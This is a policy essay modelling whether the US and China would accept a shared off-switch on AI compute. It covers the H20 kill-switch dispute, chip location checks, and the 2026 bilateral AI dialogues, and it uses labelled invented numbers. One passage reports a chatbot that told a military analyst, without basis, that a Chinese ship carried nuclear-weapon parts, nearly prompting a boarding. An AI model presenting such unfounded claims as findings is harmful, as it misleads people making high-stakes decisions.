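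### The choice a state faces

Suppose an arrangement gives a state a safety benefit worth *b* a year, because dangerous projects elsewhere become less likely. Without the arrangement, there is a yearly chance *q*₀ that somebody will disable the state's compute, at a cost of *L*₀. With it, the chance is *q*₁ and the cost is *L*₁. The state's average yearly gain from joining is

*b* + *q*₀*L*₀ − *q*₁*L*₁,

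and it should accept if this is positive.

This example uses the invented values *b* = 2, *q*₀ = 1%, *L*₀ = 200 and *L*₁ = 150. *L*₁ is lower than *L*₀ because an agreed shutdown leaves the buildings standing. Without the arrangement, the state expects to lose 2 a year (1% of 200). If it estimates *q*₁ at 4%, it expects to lose 6 a year by joining (4% of 150), or 4 after subtracting the benefit of 2. That is 2 more than it would lose by staying out, so it refuses. If it estimates *q*₁ at 2%, its net expected loss from joining is only 1, so it accepts. The state is indifferent when *q*₁ is about 2.7%.

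Both sides must pass this test, and each has to guess *q*₁ from what it thinks of the other. They can correct their guesses from experience only very slowly. A switch with a 4% yearly chance of misuse would have a 66% chance of going its first ten years without misuse, compared with 82% for a switch with a 2% yearly chance, so a decade without misuse would be only weak evidence of which risk was the true one.

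The calculation also assumes that the agreed switch replaces the threat of sabotage. But neither side can verify that the other has given up its access to networks, so that threat may continue alongside the risk from the switch. If the state still expects to lose 2 a year to sabotage, it gains from joining only if the expected annual loss from the switch is below the benefit, *b*. If *b* is 2 and misuse would cause a loss of 150, the chance of misuse would have to be under 1.3% a year.

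A state that gains a lot from an arrangement could offer a reluctant one something in return for joining. If the United States put *q*₁ at 1% and China put it at 4%, the United States would gain 2.5 and China would lose 2. Washington could then offer something that was worth more than 2 to China and reduced the American gain by less than 2.5. Access to American chips is an obvious candidate. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that Washington has already made a similar trade, securing Chinese rare earth minerals partly by suspending new export controls. However, offering chips would help only if China trusted them enough to want them.

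### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for Chinese customers, to meet the American export rules of October 2023. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export it, which stopped sales. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their advanced chips were. Reuters reported the same month that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, was preparing a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, effectively giving them an off-switch.

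Washington changed course in July and told Nvidia that it would license the H20. Later that month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called serious security risks in the H20 and to submit documents. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The next day the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked in a commentary how anyone could trust Nvidia and called for convincing proof of security.

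Nvidia published a flat denial within a week. Besides warning about hackers and the Clipper Chip, it listed uses of its processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also distinguished a hardware switch from features the owner can choose to use, such as a phone's remote wipe. Finally, it pointed out that the industry rushed to repair the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors when researchers found them.

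These arguments are strongest against secret controls that a supplier imposes on its customers. A switch that the owner had agreed to by treaty would avoid the objection about consent, but it would still create a dangerous single point of failure. A treaty could also cover only the chips in large data centres and leave out those in hospital scanners. Nvidia could not prove that its chips had no hidden command, for the same reason that no inspector could.

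On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called Nvidia's H20 chip unsafe and said a hardware backdoor could shut it down remotely. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April. It sold none to customers in China the next quarter, and about $50 million worth the quarter after, when licences were available.

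Beijing had other reasons besides fear of a kill switch. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders had taken offence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that America did not sell China even its third-best chips. Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, so the security alarm may have been partly a pretext. It was believable, though, because American politicians had publicly proposed the features the regulator complained about.

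The dispute tests only part of the acceptance condition. China faced a possible rise in *q*₁ and got no safety benefit, because nobody offered it a way to disable American chips. Its refusal shows how it regards a switch that only its rival controls, and it may object less to a shared one.

### From location checks to switches

The Chip Security Act survived the dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, lists three ways to comply: facility inspections, company statements, or a signal the chip responds to.

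The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known position sends the chip a message and times the round trip. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes no more than a millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, reports working prototypes on H100s, and argues that a software update would be enough.

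The Center for AI Safety supports the bill and says it forbids kill switches. But the clause the Center quotes only prevents the act from being interpreted as requiring one. A company could still choose to add a kill switch, and a later Congress could require it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Rep. Foster recalls that Nvidia's people responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

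In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that data-centre owners can choose to install. The company said the program only reads data, such as power use and errors, and cannot change how a chip works. Reuters reported that Nvidia's technology could also indicate which country a chip was in.

A program that only reads data cannot switch anything off, but its supplier could add that ability in an update, and the supplier's government could legally require it to. A Chinese buyer therefore has to consider what a later version might do. The June 2026 order that shut down two Anthropic models worldwide showed how quickly Washington can use a company's control over its product to cut off customers. Software that buyers can inspect and refuse to update would reassure them more than a promise about what it does now.

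The Chip Security Act is not yet law. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to that package, and the Act may be one of them. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. The Center for AI Safety argues that location checks would let America export more freely because it would know where its chips went. That may be true for exports to allies, but China would face both the tracking and the ban.

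### The state that already holds a switch

The United States and China would enter an off-switch treaty from unequal positions. American firms design the leading chips, and a company that designs a chip, signs its software and supplies its updates has a latent switch even if it never builds a special circuit. China has no comparable hold over American data centres. The treaty would therefore ask China to formalise a power that the United States partly has already, and ask the United States to give China a new one.

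China can respond by making its own chips, but they perform worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that domestic chips do 40% less work for the same money, while American chips carry a 5% chance each year of being shut down for the whole year. A company that cares only about average output should buy American, because its expected loss is 5% rather than 40%. A government may prefer domestic chips if it expects the shutdown to come during a war, when computing is worth 20 times as much to it. Its average yearly loss is then worth 100% of a normal year's work with American chips and 78% with domestic ones.

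While Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies rented them abroad. Rented computing is easier to cut off than a chip in one's own building, but the companies accepted that risk to get better performance. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The companies seem to have been warier of renting inside the United States, probably because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily there.

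Tan warned in May 2026 that Washington could use cloud access as leverage "only once", because this would push China to make more of its own chips. Washington has now begun to do so. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders even for the H200, which is stronger than the H20 and which China could buy under licence, because it was trying to build up its own industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind.

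If he is right, the American hold will last for some time, but the share of a customer's compute that a supplier can switch off can shrink quickly once the customer stops buying. If a country imports 80% of its compute, then doubles its total every year using only domestic chips, the imported share falls to 40% after one year, 20% after two and 10% after three, even if no imported chips are removed. China's factories may not manage that pace. The trend is still a problem for anyone who hopes to stop a dangerous Chinese project with a switch in American hardware, because each use of the switch, and perhaps each public discussion of it, speeds up the change.

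### The same fear among friends

Customers in friendly states also distrust suppliers that can shut off their systems. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that European providers held about 15% of Europe's cloud market and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70%. In May of that year the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions. Microsoft said it had never cut off its services to the court. Its denial, like Nvidia's in Beijing, did not settle the matter, and the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

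Fighter aircraft offer a useful comparison. In March 2025, after Washington suspended intelligence for Ukraine, European politicians asked whether the American F-35 had a kill switch. The Pentagon said it did not, but the aircraft's owners depend on American parts and software anyway. Portugal's defence minister cited doubts about American reliability when he discussed whether to buy the F-35. Denmark ordered 16 more that October, despite its quarrel with Washington over Greenland. It presumably judged that the benefit was large and the alternatives were worse. In the acceptance condition, this means a high *b* can outweigh a good deal of distrust.

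Countries in South-East Asia worry more about American rules than about the United States being able to disable their data centres. Tan expects them to object if the United States makes their data centres vet customers on its behalf, since this would cost them revenue and extend American authority over facilities on their soil. Some might choose Chinese chips to avoid the requirement.

The US government has made a similar argument about one of its own suppliers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security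 risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The legal position is unsettled. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and The Next Web reports that in October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. But the Pentagon's reasoning closely resembles the Chinese regulator's, because both treated a supplier's power over a product as a danger in itself. A government that will not tolerate such power in an American company would find it very hard to accept a shutdown mechanism that Beijing partly controlled.

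### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. They held the first in New York in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

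A near miss had just shown why such a system might be useful. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN story, published two days before the New York meeting, about an American military analyst who had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship that spring. The chatbot wrote that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The article suggests that this episode prompted the agreement, but it infers this from the timing, and neither government has connected the two.

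After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

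The Chinese side wanted to settle the details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, the account that had attacked the H20, set out three aims for November. The governments should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should decide which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens to a government that fails to report. They should also bring more countries into the discussion. The second aim would oblige governments to report incidents, which is a much larger step than setting up a telephone line.

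Bessent's hopes were more limited. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the November summit in Shenzhen, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

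The main result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This is wider than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not say whether the new agreement would cover a cyberattack on a data centre. If it did, it would rule out sabotage by a fully automatic system, but not sabotage that a president ordered out of fear.

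None of the announced steps would enable either country to disable the other's compute or forbid it from doing so. The incident channel could still help with a false trigger, because a government whose chips had suddenly stopped could use it to ask why. The talks also left out chip export controls, although easing them is the most obvious concession the United States could offer. According to 虎嗅网, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the controls were not on the September agenda, and new American controls came only days before the Shenzhen summit.

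### Exposure, cheating and small promises

Some writers think shared exposure to harm will bring Washington and Beijing together. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states that can sabotage one another to prefer an orderly arrangement. The 2025 trade dispute gives this view some support. When Washington extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies, Beijing imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons need. Both sides then backed down and agreed to a one-year truce, which they extended by two months in September 2026.

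Tan calls the truce a "tactical pause", and both countries are still trying to escape their dependence. Trade restrictions are also easier to bargain over than sabotage, since a government can announce them, apply them gradually and lift them the next month. The truce shows that two vulnerable governments can stop hurting each other, but neither has agreed to stay vulnerable, which is harder.

Experts consulted for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room for cooperation where both countries face the same danger, as in cybersecurity. A criminal gang with a powerful model threatens banks in both Shanghai and New York, and neither government becomes weaker by helping the other stop it. This shared danger is a sounder basis for an incident channel than for an off-switch, which works only because it can harm the states that share it.

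Other states refuse because they expect a rival to cheat on any agreement it signs. In early September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Bessent argues that America's technological lead is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States looks no more dependable to Beijing. In under two years it blocked sales of the H20 chip to China, allowed them, licensed the stronger H200 and then tightened its rules again.

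The danger of cheating depends on what the states have promised. Under a complete shutdown, a few hidden chips could be decisive, so the risk of cheating is a strong objection to a mutual off-switch. It is a weak objection to the agreements of 2026, because a government that fails to report an accident gains much less and its rival loses little by having trusted it.

That difference is the main argument for starting small. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, similarly saw the summit's emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an effort to make stability more durable. Former American officials have added the more self-interested reason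 that Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses through talks. Chinese officials can see this reasoning, which may make them less frank.

Small promises also produce evidence faster than large ones. A state might misuse an off-switch once in 25 years, but it could have a dozen reportable incidents in a single year. If its rival already knew about some of them from other sources, the rival could check whether the reports were honest. After two or three years, the rival would have a basis for its estimate of *q*₁. That estimate would still be partly a guess, though a narrower one, because honesty about minor accidents is weaker evidence of how a government would behave with a decisive advantage within reach.

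### Which designs reduce which fears

The acceptance condition can show how design changes might persuade a reluctant state to join. The table starts with the state that refused when *q*₁ was 4% and gives invented values for each change. The last column assumes that the threat of sabotage, worth 2 a year, continues after the state joins.

| Design | Safety benefit (*b*) | Chance of being disabled by the switch (*q*₁) | Cost (*L*₁) | Gain if sabotage ends | Gain if sabotage continues |
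|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4% | 150 | −2 | −4 |
| Reversible | 2 | 5% | 90 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Needs the votes of neutral states | 1.5 | 2% | 150 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Ends after three days unless renewed | 1 | 5% | 30 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| All three together | 0.75 | 2.5% | 20 | +2.25 | +0.25 |

Each change makes the switch more acceptable, but two also make it less effective against a dangerous project. The combined design has less than half the original safety benefit. Governments are also slightly more likely to order a reversible or short shutdown, because they hesitate less over a step they can undo. If sabotage continues, only the combined design is acceptable, by a narrow margin.

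Making a shutdown reversible helps most with a state's fear of a mistake, but does little to ease a fear of blackmail, because a supplier that can stop a country's chips for a week can threaten to do so again whenever it wants a concession. China's complaint about the H20 chip reflected this second fear. To accept a shared shutdown capability, China would probably need a switch that no American company or official could operate alone, in hardware that Chinese engineers had helped to design.

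Holding keys in several countries would meet part of that demand, though quorums and pressure on neutral states would remain problems. It would also suit European governments, which now depend on American decisions in which they have no vote. But the United States would have to share a power it now holds alone, and would want something in return, such as inspection of Chinese sites.

A time limit on each shutdown reduces the damage from a surprise attack and the value of hidden compute. A time limit on the treaty itself, such as expiry after five years, lets a state leave if it finds that its rival has cheated. That might make signing easier in Washington, where the fear of cheating is strongest, but it would also give both sides a date to prepare for.

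A change in how dangerous governments believe AI to be can affect their decision more than any feature of the switch. If a state concluded after an accident that *b* was worth 10 instead of 2, it would gain 6 a year from the original design and accept it without any of these refinements. But if each government blamed the other for the accident and doubled its estimate of *q*₁ to 8%, the gain would fall to zero.
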